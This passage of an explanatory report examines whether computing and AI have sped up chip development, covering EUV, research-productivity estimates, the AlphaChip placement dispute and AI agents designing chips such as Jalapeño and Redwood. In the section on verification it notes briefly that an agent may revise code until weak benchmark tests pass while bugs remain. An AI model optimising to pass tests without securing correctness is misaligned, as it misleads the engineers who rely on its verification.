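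Engineers used computers to help design the mirrors and simulate the hot tin. They also had to make mirrors smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre, and run the source for long periods to learn how tin debris damaged it. They then had to develop masks and resists to suit the new light. Each version needed parts from specialist suppliers, so engineers still had to wait for the next machine, even if a faster simulation could rule out some failed designs.

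Computing may even have contributed to EUV's delay by making it less urgent. OPC and multiple masks let factories keep shrinking chips with 193-nanometre light long after they had expected to replace it. Funding also affected the schedule, and a company with less to gain from smaller transistors might have given up. So EUV's schedule isn't an exact measure of how much help faster computers gave, but it is strong evidence that they didn't shorten every slow part of process development.

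The next version of EUV collects a wider cone of light, with an NA of 0.55. Intel began receiving the first such machine in late 2023, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the technology was not yet ready for high-volume manufacturing.

### How much more research Moore's law needs

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the doubling of chip density described by Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

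Their method starts with a simple definition:

g = P × S

where g is the growth rate of transistor counts, S is the effective number of researchers and P is research productivity. Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper explains the details. They treated g as constant at 35 percent a year, which with continuous compounding means a doubling every two years. To estimate S, they added up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, and divided it by the average income of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired.

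Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while chip density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold. That is an average fall of 6.8 percent a year, which halves productivity about every ten years.

The fall itself is much more certain than its size, which depends on which spending is counted. Bloom and colleagues got a factor of 8 when they used patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors. A broader count gave 26, and counting only Intel's spending gave 347. Intel's figure is misleading because the company was tiny in 1971, with only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. Bloom and colleagues' January 2017 draft put the main estimate at 75.

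These totals mix process technology with chip design, since companies like Intel did both. To isolate process technology, an analysis on Nintil, a science and technology blog, counts only TSMC and the equipment makers, which don't design processors. Their research spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 8-fold after adjusting for wages. Research effort therefore doubled every six or seven years, compared with about every ten in Bloom and colleagues' main estimate. This shows that effort grew outside Intel too, though the figure probably exaggerates the growth of process research as a whole, because TSMC was still young in 1995 and later took over work from companies that stopped making their own chips.

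### Objections to the measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on how one defines an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly doubts that exponential growth should be the default expectation.

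Bloom and colleagues accept that they chose their definition for convenience, and say that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" This answers the objection in the case of Moore's law, because whether a runaway is possible depends on how much research each doubling needs.

Another problem is duplicated work. If twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many ideas, duplication explains part of the apparent fall in productivity. Bloom and colleagues tested this by raising the number of researchers to the power of 3/4. That reduces the increase in effort from 18-fold to about 9-fold, which is still large.

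Transistor counts may also be the wrong measure of progress. Kressel argues in *The end of Moore's Law?* that computing systems can keep improving even as transistors approach physical limits. On that view, some research went into benefits that transistor counts don't measure, such as lower power use. Nintil's result for manufacturers partly avoids this problem because it excludes design companies, but manufacturers also work on power and reliability.

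Other economists have found that research is not generally becoming less productive. According to the magazine *Asterisk*, a 2025 study by Fort and colleagues found that the average American firm's patents per dollar of research had risen by about 50 percent since 1977, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that returns to research in manufacturing rose between 1976 and 2018.

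These findings don't contradict the result for chips. A patent can be valuable without helping to double transistor counts, and new industries can make up for slower progress in old ones. A passage from the Census Bureau research, quoted by himaginary (2025) in the Japanese economics blog *研究開発の収益の上昇*, acknowledges that growth in transistor counts slows as designs approach physical limits.

### Better computers and lower research productivity

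Research productivity fell while researchers' computers improved enormously. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending adjusted for wages. As the OECD points out, this is not a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. A million dollars bought far more computing in 2014 than in 1971, but the measure doesn't adjust for that improvement. If better computers made research more effective, the benefit should therefore appear as higher research productivity. Bloom and colleagues make the same point about any useful idea that comes from outside the industry.

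Measured productivity still fell, so the growing difficulty of each doubling must have outweighed whatever help the computers gave. But the total can't show how large either effect was. Suppose research productivity is proportional to

Cᵃ/D

where C is the speed of researchers' computers, *a* is the measure of loop strength used earlier for the 2008 debate, and D is the difficulty of the next doubling. If computers improved as fast as transistor counts, C rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Each row below gives the same 18-fold fall in productivity.

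| Value of *a* | Gain in productivity from better computers | Rise in difficulty needed to explain the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 18 times |
| 0.01 | 1.16 times | 21 times |
| 0.5 | 1,700 times | 31,000 times |
| 1 | 3 million times | 53 million times |

The data fit all four rows, so we can't tell from them whether computers barely helped or whether research would have almost stopped without them. Nintil asks why difficulty should grow faster than the power of the available tools, and has no good explanation. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so fast in semiconductors because research effort grew so fast and used up the easier ideas sooner.

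The figures count against the strongest claim about the loop, that better computers more than made up for the rising difficulty. If they had, a constant research effort would have produced faster and faster doublings. Instead, companies had to spend 18 times as much, after adjusting for wages, to keep the doublings coming at about the same rate. Economists have used the same data to estimate the returns to research in models of the loop. To measure what the computers contributed, they would need to compare research teams that worked on the same problem with very different amounts of computing.

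## Machine learning for chip layout and optimisation, since 2020

Chip layout allows this kind of comparison on a small scale, because researchers can give several programs the same design and measure the results and the computing each one used. Placement programs traditionally started afresh with every chip, so they did not improve with experience. Around 2020, Google began to use a program that is trained on earlier chips before it lays out new ones, including new generations of its TPU.

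### How AlphaChip places a block

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, Nature, 2021) described the chip-placement program that Google later named AlphaChip.

A large chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and calculating units. A block can contain hundreds of macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories, and millions of small logic gates called standard cells. AlphaChip decides where the macros go. Placing connected macros far apart lengthens the wires and delays signals, but packing too many together may leave no room for the wires between them. Placing 1,000 objects on a grid of 1,000 squares allows more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ arrangements, while the board game Go has about 10³⁶⁰ positions.

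AlphaChip treats placement as a game with one macro per turn. The state of the game includes the circuit's connections, the sizes of its parts, the layout so far and the next macro to place. An action is a choice of any grid square where that macro fits. The reward is zero until the last macro is down. A simpler program then places the standard cells in clusters, and AlphaChip receives the reward

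R = −W − λC − γD

where W is the estimated length of the wires, C is how crowded they are, D is how densely the parts are packed, and λ and γ are weights, both set to 0.01 in the Nature experiments. AlphaChip adjusts its neural network to make the choices that led to high rewards more likely, and plays again. This method is called reinforcement learning.

The reward doesn't include whether signals arrive on time. Commercial design software can check this, but evaluating one layout can take up to 72 hours, which is too slow for a program that learns from thousands of attempts.

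AlphaChip learns from earlier designs during pre-training. For the main results, Google pre-trained it on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then gave it up to six hours on each new block. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, a small open-source processor, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six.

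### Hours against months

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those that took people months of intense effort. They compared the two on five TPU blocks. The most delayed signal was less late in AlphaChip's layout on all five, but the total lateness of all signals was worse on three. AlphaChip's wires ranged from 0.3 percent longer to 6 percent shorter. These results fit the claim of "superior or comparable" quality, but the improvement was modest and uneven.

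The claim about time is harder to check. Igor Markov, a chip layout specialist at the design software company Synopsys, became one of AlphaChip's main critics. Markov (2024) points out in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the Nature paper gives no design time for any individual block and doesn't divide the human time into stages. Designers may have spent much of that time waiting for computers. If they tried 20 layouts in turn and waited 72 hours for each evaluation, the waiting alone would take two months.

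Markov also objects that the six-hour figure excludes pre-training. This matters less if Google can reuse the trained network, since 48 hours of pre-training spread over 25 blocks adds about two hours per block.

### Tests against older methods

Critics argued that AlphaChip had beaten weak competitors. Their preferred competitor was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. An annealing program starts with any layout and repeatedly moves or swaps macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

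e^(−Δ/τ)

where τ is a "temperature" that falls during the run. Accepting some bad changes early helps the program escape from layouts that no single move can improve. It learns nothing from earlier chips.

A second team at Google, Bae and colleagues, described an improved version of the annealing program in a 2022 manuscript. Markov reports that the improved program usually found better layouts than AlphaChip in less time, and that pre-training AlphaChip made little difference. Google declined to publish the manuscript after an internal committee decided that its experiments did not support its conclusions. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov co-wrote the manuscript and failed to disclose this when he cited it as independent evidence.

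In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not released as source code and tested it on public designs. Annealing, human designers and commercial software from Cadence generally did better than Google's method. Kahng, who also led the earlier tests of old and new placement software, was the senior author of RePlAce, research software that Google claimed AlphaChip had beaten.

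In September 2023, Nature added a note to the paper warning that its performance claims were in question, and began a second peer review. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor told them in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, Nature removed the note and published an addendum by Goldie and colleagues. Google also released a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Markov replied that the addendum gave results for only one more secret block and did not answer his main objections. He also repeated allegations of fraud from a former Google employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues reject these allegations and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the employee said he had no evidence for his suspicion.

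They also replied that the San Diego test was unfair because Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training, stopped training early, and used chip designs for older manufacturing processes. The test also used half as many GPUs and only 26 collectors instead of 512. Collectors are the programs that play the placement game and send the results to the network.

The San Diego team then corrected most of these problems and repeated the work. A journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025, after two rounds of peer review.

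| Test | Designs | Competitors | Computing for AlphaChip | Pre-training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's blind test, 2020 | 20 TPU blocks | Two commercial programs, people | Not given | Not given | AlphaChip beat the programs 13 to 4 and 15 to 1, with ties on the rest |
| Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2021 | 5 TPU blocks | People, RePlAce | 16 GPUs, up to 6 hours | 20 TPU blocks | Latest signal least late on all 5 |
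| Bae and colleagues, 2022 | 20 TPU blocks, 17 older public circuits | Annealing, RePlAce | Same as in Nature | Tried, with little effect | Annealing usually better |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2023 | 3 modern public designs, each in 2 processes, and the older circuits | Annealing, people, Cadence, RePlAce | 8 GPUs, 26 collectors | None | Annealing, people and Cadence generally better |
| Cheng and colleagues, update | 3 modern public designs, each in 3 processes, and 3 sizes of Google's Ariane | Annealing, people, Cadence, RePlAce | 8 GPUs, 256 collectors, 36 to 189 hours | Google's released network | Mostly the same as in 2023 |

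In the update, annealing scored better than the pre-trained AlphaChip on AlphaChip's own reward in six of the nine main tests and used less wire in seven. AlphaChip had less total lateness in five of the nine according to the paper's table, or six according to its text. Human designers took less than 12 hours for each design and used less wire than AlphaChip in all six tests of the two larger designs. Cadence's program used less wire than AlphaChip in all nine tests.

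The methods differed much more in how much computing they used. On the BlackParrot design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting each GPU as ten ordinary processors. Annealing used about 900 processor-hours, and Cadence's program used fewer than three, finishing in 20 minutes.

A likely reason for these results is that AlphaChip's reward poorly predicts the quality of the finished chip. Cheng and colleagues compared the rewards of 30 layouts with measurements after routing, using a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power, and less than 0.1 for both measures of how late signals arrive. A program can therefore keep improving its reward without improving the chip's timing.

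### Disagreements about fact and about fairness

Markov says Google engineers reviewed the 2023 study and raised no objections. Goldie and colleagues say the engineers raised several, including the lack of computing power, and that the authors ignored these objections. Outsiders can't settle this part of the dispute without the correspondence.

The 2023 study suggested that AlphaChip had relied on a rough layout from commercial software, which shortened wires by up to 10 percent. Goldie and colleagues replied that this step was unnecessary. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with newer code, the rough layout gave no advantage, which supports Google's position.

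The two sides mostly agree on what the released code contains but describe it differently. The learning program is public, Google provides two supporting functions only in compiled form, and the TPU blocks are secret. Goldie and colleagues call the code fully open-source and say that a second Google team reproduced the results. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025. Google and DeepMind did not provide any benchmarks when Communications of the ACM asked for them.

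The arguments about computing power, pre-training and older software are about what counts as a fair test. Cheng and colleagues still used fewer GPUs and collectors than Google, but they ran AlphaChip for much longer. Each of their main tests of the pre-trained network used three to nine times the GPU-hours allowed in the Nature experiments, on GPUs of the same generation. They also cite a later Google paper indicating that extra collectors speed up training but don't improve the layouts. A lack of computing power is therefore no longer a convincing explanation for AlphaChip's results.

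The value of pre-training is less settled. Pre-training clearly helped on the largest version of Ariane, which has 532 macros, because an untrained network could not learn to place it. Even so, annealing used 12 percent less wire than the pre-trained network and took 10 hours instead of 189. Google advises users to pre-train on their own blocks, The Decoder reports, and Google's engineers can pre-train on earlier versions of the chip they are designing. Cheng and colleagues tried pre-training on altered copies of their test designs, but this worked less well than Google's network. They could not test pre-training on similar blocks that a company had built up over years.

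Goldie and colleagues also consider it unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software released years later. This objection is reasonable if the comparison is used to judge the 2021 claims, but it matters less to an engineer choosing a tool today. On one design, Cheng and colleagues also tried Cadence versions 19.1 and 20.1, which predate the Nature paper, and got similar layouts.

Google's blind test and the San Diego results could both be right, since they used different designs. In Google's test, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing how each had been made. This is a good method, but Google says its software licences prevent it from publishing the comparison. There is strong public evidence that AlphaChip is not the best general method for placing macros, but that evidence doesn't show that Google was wrong to use it on TPUs.

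Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence, and research on the method continues. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues that AlphaChip learns too little from each attempt because it receives a reward only at the end, and proposes learning from human experts' layouts instead. As the title suggests, the researchers still treat expert quality as a goal.

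### What faster placement saves

Google uses AlphaChip's layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the TPU v5p, 25 in the next-generation Trillium and 7 in the Axion processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that AlphaChip has accelerated the design cycle, but gives no project schedules.

The formula for development time gives a rough upper limit on how much time faster placement could save. Suppose placement takes three months of human work, during which nothing else can proceed. Reducing it to six hours would shorten the hypothetical project above from 36 months to 33, a saving of 8 percent. For a 15-month project like the first TPU, the saving would be 20 percent. The real saving is probably smaller, because engineers can place different blocks at the same time, while others are still checking the logic.

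Mirhoseini and colleagues estimated that AlphaChip could save thousands of hours of human effort for each new TPU generation. On a project the size of AMD's Zen, even 10,000 hours would be half a percent of the total effort.

The tape-out dates show no sign of acceleration either. Goldie and colleagues' timeline puts the tape-outs of the three TPUs with AlphaChip layouts in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. They were about 13 months apart, although the number of AlphaChip blocks rose from 10 to 25. These dates measure the time between products, so they don't rule out individual projects having become shorter.

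Fast placement might do more to improve the chip than to finish it sooner. Mirhoseini and colleagues expected that engineers could use it to compare many possible architectures, which had been impractical when each comparison took months. In the formula, AlphaChip replaces human work with computation. That computation takes only six hours, so computers ten times as fast would save only about five hours more, and automating the step doesn't make the project much more sensitive to computer speed.

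### Nvidia's standard cells

Nvidia has automated the design of standard cells, which are tiny layouts of a few transistors and wires. Each cell has to meet the factory's complicated rules. These rules change with each manufacturing process, so engineers have to redraw a library of thousands of cells.

*NVCell* (2021) describes a program that uses reinforcement learning to help arrange the transistors and fix rule violations. The researchers tested it on more than 1,000 single-row cells from a commercial library, and it produced layouts with no rule violations for over 92 percent of them. Of the layouts it generated, 15 percent were narrower than the library's versions and less than 2 percent were wider. Small savings in width can add up because a chip can contain millions of copies of a cell. But the library's designers had not always aimed for the narrowest possible cell, so the comparison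 somewhat overstates the program's advantage.

Nvidia's researchers later added a language model to suggest which transistors to group together. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024) reports cells up to 19.4 percent smaller and 23.5 percent more error-free layouts than an advanced earlier method produced. The tests covered data-storing cells for a 2-nanometre process, which are among the hardest to lay out.

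Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that moving a cell library to a new process used to take about ten people most of a year, but that a couple of GPUs could now do 92 percent of the work in a few days, leaving people to finish the rest. These figures are the company's own estimates.

The task's ten person-years are less than 1 percent of the roughly 1,350 that press reports imply for Microsoft's Maia chip. The effect on the schedule could be larger, because engineers can't finish a layout without cells. If the hypothetical 36-month project had to wait a year for the library, removing that wait would cut it to 24 months. Usually, though, engineers can prepare the library while others design the logic, and one library can serve several chips.

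### Optimisers from Synopsys and Cadence

Commercial layout software has many settings, such as how aggressively to reduce power and how tightly to pack the cells. Engineers used to choose settings, run the software, study the result and try again. Synopsys introduced DSO.ai in 2020, and Cadence followed with Cerebrus in 2021. Both products run many combinations of settings in parallel and use machine learning to choose which to try next. They can also apply what they learn on one project to another.

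The published results are company claims. In Synopsys's launch announcement, a Samsung executive said DSO.ai needed as little as three days to find results that usually took several experts more than a month. By early 2023, Synopsys was reporting 100 commercial tape-outs, with more than three times the productivity and up to 25 percent lower power. The memory maker SK hynix reported up to 15 percent less cell area and a chip 5 percent smaller. Cadence claimed up to ten times the productivity and up to 20 percent better power, performance and area.

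Lower power and smaller area are improvements to the chip, while Samsung's three days is the time taken to finish one step. Saving four weeks on a step would shorten the hypothetical project by about 3 percent if all other work had to wait for that step. If engineers spent two of the project's 18 months of human work adjusting settings, making them ten times as productive at it would shorten the project by 1.8 months, or 5 percent.

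These claims also lack the comparison that caused so much trouble for AlphaChip, against a simpler search given the same computers and the same amount of time. A company that runs hundreds of combinations of settings might find a good one without machine learning, so Synopsys or Cadence would need that comparison to measure what the learning adds.

### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, had changed the design of a circuit for a future TPU. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system works. A person supplies instructions, some working code and a program that scores new versions. Language models propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests them, and AlphaEvolve builds on the best correct versions.

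Google gave AlphaEvolve the hardware code for a TPU arithmetic circuit used in multiplying matrices. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. The aim was to reduce area and power, but Google published no figure for either.

Google also said that its ordinary synthesis software had independently found the same improvement later in the design process, so the finished circuit would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Google did not report any saving in development time, and simplifying one circuit is a tiny part of designing a TPU.

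Google reported that AlphaEvolve made one important routine in its AI training software 23 percent faster on average, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These gains come from software that runs on existing chips, so they are not evidence that the next TPU will take less time to design.

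## Language models that write and check chip designs, since 2023

Placement programs work on a circuit that engineers have already designed. Since 2023, researchers have tried to get large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to design the circuit itself. The first attempts needed a lot of human help. *GPT4AIGChip* (2023) describes a system that wrote parts of AI accelerators (chips that run neural networks) by following examples from a prepared library. People had to assemble the parts and correct the connections between them, and the system did not include verification.

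In 2026, one company said its AI had designed and verified an accelerator in under two weeks, and another said its models had helped take a much larger chip to tape-out in nine months. Both used AI agents, language models that can run other programs and act on the results.

### How an agent works on a chip

An agent starts from a human-written specification, writes hardware description code and a set of tests, and runs them in a simulator. If, for example, the simulator reports that an adder gave 7 instead of 8 on the 212th clock cycle, the agent traces the wrong value back to a line of code, changes the line and runs the tests again.

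Once the tests pass, the agent runs the synthesis, placement and routing programs. Their reports might show that a signal takes 1.2 nanoseconds to arrive when the clock ticks every 1.0 nanoseconds. The agent could split that calculation across two ticks, but the result would then arrive one tick later, and other parts of the chip might read it too early. So the agent has to simulate the design again. It repeats these steps until the design passes its tests and meets its targets for speed, power and area.

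Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, told an industry forum that his team starts hundreds of agents to work on verification, timing and chip area, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of each problem and adjust the settings of the design software. Engineers work in much the same way, but a company can run many agents at once and leave them running overnight.

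The design software then limits how fast the agents can work. According to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the industry, a change that looks good after synthesis often turns out worse after placement and routing, and finding out can take days. Agents may therefore make chip schedules depend more on computer speed. If agents took over half of the 18 months of human work in the hypothetical 36-month project, and did it with one extra month of computation, the project would take 28 months, including 7 of computation. Computers ten times as fast would then save 23 percent of the schedule, compared with 15 percent in the original project.

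### Why checking is harder than writing

Hardware code has to be correct in every bit and on every clock cycle, and engineers can't rewrite a chip's logic after the factory has made it. An agent also has to work out what to test. Suppose a specification says a counter should stop at its maximum value, but the model interprets it to mean the counter should restart from zero. If the same model writes the design and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both, and the faulty design will pass.

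Some of the data for training and testing models covers only individual checks. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a collection of about 20,000 short pieces of hardware code for practising them. A model can do well on these without being able to read a whole specification and decide which checks the chip needs.

Passing a benchmark's tests can also be weak evidence that a design is correct. *GateTruth* (2026) planted small bugs in 46 correct designs from RTLLM, a public benchmark, then ran the benchmark's own tests on them. The tests caught 74 percent of the bugs in the median design, but only 57 percent of the bugs across all the designs. An agent that revises its code until such tests pass could easily stop while the code still has a bug.

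The most demanding widely used benchmark is Nvidia's CVDP, which has 783 problems written by people. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) gives 33.56 percent as the best published score for a single attempt at each of 302 code-writing problems. That score came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what the best models can do now. *Arch* (2026), which proposes a hardware language designed for AI to write, reports that solutions in the new language passed the tests on all 94 code-completion problems. These scores can't all be compared directly because, as *ACE-RTL* (2026) warns, a system that gets several tries at each problem has an advantage over one that gets a single try.

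None of these scores covers verification. The set of 302 code-writing problems excludes 187 others that ask for tests or checks, because grading those requires a commercial simulator from Cadence. Models making a single attempt do particularly badly on verification, according to *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026). *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (March 2026) still described leading models' scores on CVDP as relatively low, and reported no known earlier tests of agents on the problems designed for them.

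CVDP's problems are also much smaller than real designs. The 302 code-writing problems average 43 lines of code. *AgentDV* (2026), which describes a verification agent, uses complete blocks from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The encryption block alone has 27,591 lines. A high score on CVDP is therefore good evidence that a model can write a small circuit from a clear description, but poor evidence that it can verify a chip.

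### Four designs from 2026

Claims about design speed depend heavily on when timing starts and stops. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe VerCore, a small processor that their agent designed. *AI with Authority* (2026) describes a complete system, from application software down to a chip, that one person built by directing a group of agents. OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom announced Jalapeño, a data-centre chip. The startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an accelerator for robots, drones and similar devices.

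| Design | Who makes the claim | Clock | What people supplied | Manufactured chip | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | Krishna and colleagues | 12 hours, from requirements to finished layout | 219 words of requirements | None reported | None reported, but they promised to release the code |
| One-person system | *AI with Authority* | 5 weeks, from empty files to tape-out | Direction of the agents | Submitted for manufacture | None reported, though a computer checked the proofs |
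| Jalapeño | OpenAI and Broadcom | 9 months, from first hardware code to tape-out | Architecture, engineering teams, Broadcom's technology | Yes | Analysts watched performance tests, but did not measure the AI's contribution |
| Redwood | Architect Labs | Under 2 weeks, from specification to verified design | Specification by two architects | None, runs on an FPGA | Public demonstrations, but no independent measurements reported |

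### Small chips designed by agents

The VerCore processor is the clearest example of an agent working alone. Given a page of requirements or less, the agent wrote the code and tests, fixed the bugs and produced several versions of the layout in 12 hours. The processor is designed to run at 1.48 gigahertz. Krishna and colleagues report that it matches the Celeron SU2300, an old Intel laptop processor, on CoreMark, a small standard benchmark.

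VerCore is also tiny, with a layout 70 micrometres on each side, so about 200 copies would fit in a square millimetre. It uses RISC-V, a free processor standard with many open-source designs online, and the language model had probably learned from some of them. The same team later reported, in a paper cited in *CHIA* (2026), that an improved agent had built an AI accelerator in 80 hours.

These successes don't show how often such projects work, because a single working processor may have come after many failed attempts. *LACE* (2026), which uses agents to add new instructions to existing processors, concludes that none of the earlier language-model methods it reviews can generate whole RISC-V processors with high success rates.

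*AI with Authority* describes a chip design that one person made with ordinary consumer AI products, working evenings and weekends. The project started from empty files on 6 July 2026, and five weeks later the design went to a community shuttle, a service that puts many customers' designs on the same wafer to share the cost. By then, a proof-checking program had verified mathematical claims about the system, to standards that differed between layers. Expert teams took years to build earlier verified systems of this kind.

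Proofs address part of the verification problem, because the program that checks them doesn't depend on the language model being right. But they can't reveal that the person asked for the wrong thing. A chip submitted in August would normally take months to come back from the factory, so the five weeks measure only how quickly one person can finish a design.

### Jalapeño's nine months

Jalapeño, a chip designed for inference (running a trained AI model), is the strongest example that has been manufactured. In June 2026, OpenAI said the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was the fastest cycle ever for a high-performance chip of this type. The company credited close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and its own models, which it said sped up "parts of the design and optimization process".

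The nine-month figure excludes a lot of earlier work. It covers the period from the first hardware code to tape-out, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI had a concept for the architecture in late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in SemiAnalysis's *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the project's first hiring to mid-2024 and tape-out to November 2025. Fortune (2024), citing Reuters, reported that by October 2024 OpenAI already had about 20 chip engineers, some of whom had helped design Google's TPUs, and was working with Broadcom.

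| Clock starts | Clock stops | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| First hardware code, early 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 months |
| Architecture concept, late 2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 1 year |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 16 months |
| First hardware code, early 2025 | Planned first deployment, end of 2026 | 22 months |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Planned first deployment, end of 2026 | 30 months |

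About a decade earlier, Google designed, manufactured and installed its first TPU in 15 months without language models. Jalapeño will take longer than that, even counting from the first hardware code. A team can therefore set a record for reaching tape-out without setting one for delivering a working product. Jalapeño is a far more complex chip than the first TPU, so the longer schedule doesn't mean that OpenAI's engineers were slow.

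OpenAI did not name a project to compare Jalapeño with. Futurum Group says that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is considered fast for a leading accelerator. Jalapeño took about a year, so it may have been 6 to 12 months faster. That is a large difference, but AI was only one of several possible causes. OpenAI could use packaging technology that Broadcom had spent a decade developing for similar chips. It also had a lot of money, an experienced team and a single clear purpose for the chip.

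OpenAI later wrote in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI explored possible implementations, shortened the cycle of design, measurement and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits. According to OpenAI figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, the units that multiply matrices became 10 percent smaller than the human version, and the units that process lists of numbers became 8 percent smaller. OpenAI also claimed a 56 percent improvement in one kind of multiplier, but the reports don't specify whether this was in speed, power or area.

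These are improvements to the chip, and OpenAI has published no estimate of how much time its models saved overall. The closest is a remark by its president, Greg Brockman, quoted in Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, that the models had cut weeks from the schedule. He didn't think they had found anything human designers couldn't have, but said some of it would have taken the designers another month. If the models saved one month, the project would have taken ten months instead of nine without them, so they saved 10 percent. The agents that worked on verification and timing overnight may have saved more.

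The evidence that the chip works is much better. Shan and colleagues watched it run performance tests on three public AI models at OpenAI's laboratory, although OpenAI supplied the figures and the visitors did not run their full set of tests. They conclude from the short schedule that AI is speeding up chip design, but the team might have been almost as fast without AI. A better test would be for the same company to design two similar chips, one with AI agents and one without.

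Agents did not remove the months of manufacturing and testing that follow tape-out. Jalapeño also needed another round of manufacturing, and by August 2026 a revised version with about 25 percent better performance per watt was in the factory. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most chips arriving late in the year.

Agents may be able to do more now than they did on Jalapeño, since its designers worked mostly with models from 2025. The better models of 2026 came too late for its first tape-out, though OpenAI says they have since helped to program it. Software that AI wrote for the chip ran selected parts of GPT-OSS, one of OpenAI's public models, 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the existing software by human experts. A new chip needs such software to be useful, so having AI write it could shorten the wait between manufacture and deployment.

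### Redwood's two weeks

Architect Labs claims a much larger role for AI. Two human architects wrote a specification for Redwood, and the company says its AI system produced everything else in under two weeks, including the hardware code, tests, mathematical proofs and low-level software. *Redwood* (2026), the company's technical paper, says people did not intervene below the level of the specification. After the architects changed the specification, the system could redesign the hardware, verify it again and load it onto an FPGA within 48 hours. The press release excludes tests of the whole chip from the 48-hour figure because they had to wait for the design software to finish running.

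The two weeks run from the completed specification to a design running on an FPGA at 250 megahertz. The company doesn't say how long the architects spent writing the specification. Redwood has not reached tape-out, so the two weeks don't include physical layout for a real manufacturing process, or manufacturing and testing the chip. They also don't include the time needed to build the AI system, which the company can reuse.

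Architect Labs says its tests exercised more than 95 percent of the code and of the listed functions in every block. This measure, called coverage, shows how much of a design the tests have exercised but not whether the design is correct. For example, a test can run the code that adds two numbers without ever trying two numbers too large for the result to fit. Since the AI wrote both the design and the tests, it could also have made the same mistakes in both. The FPGA is a useful additional check because it ran real AI models with billions of parameters, and Architect Labs says the first version it loaded onto the FPGA contained no bugs.

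The claims about performance are weaker. Architect Labs estimates that a Redwood chip made with Samsung's 8-nanometre process would do 1.75 times as much work as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and use about 47 percent less power. This compares a projection based on FPGA measurements with a product already on sale (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*). The analyst Jon Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls Redwood "a prototype and a projection". Nvidia has announced a successor for 2027 that it says will be much faster.

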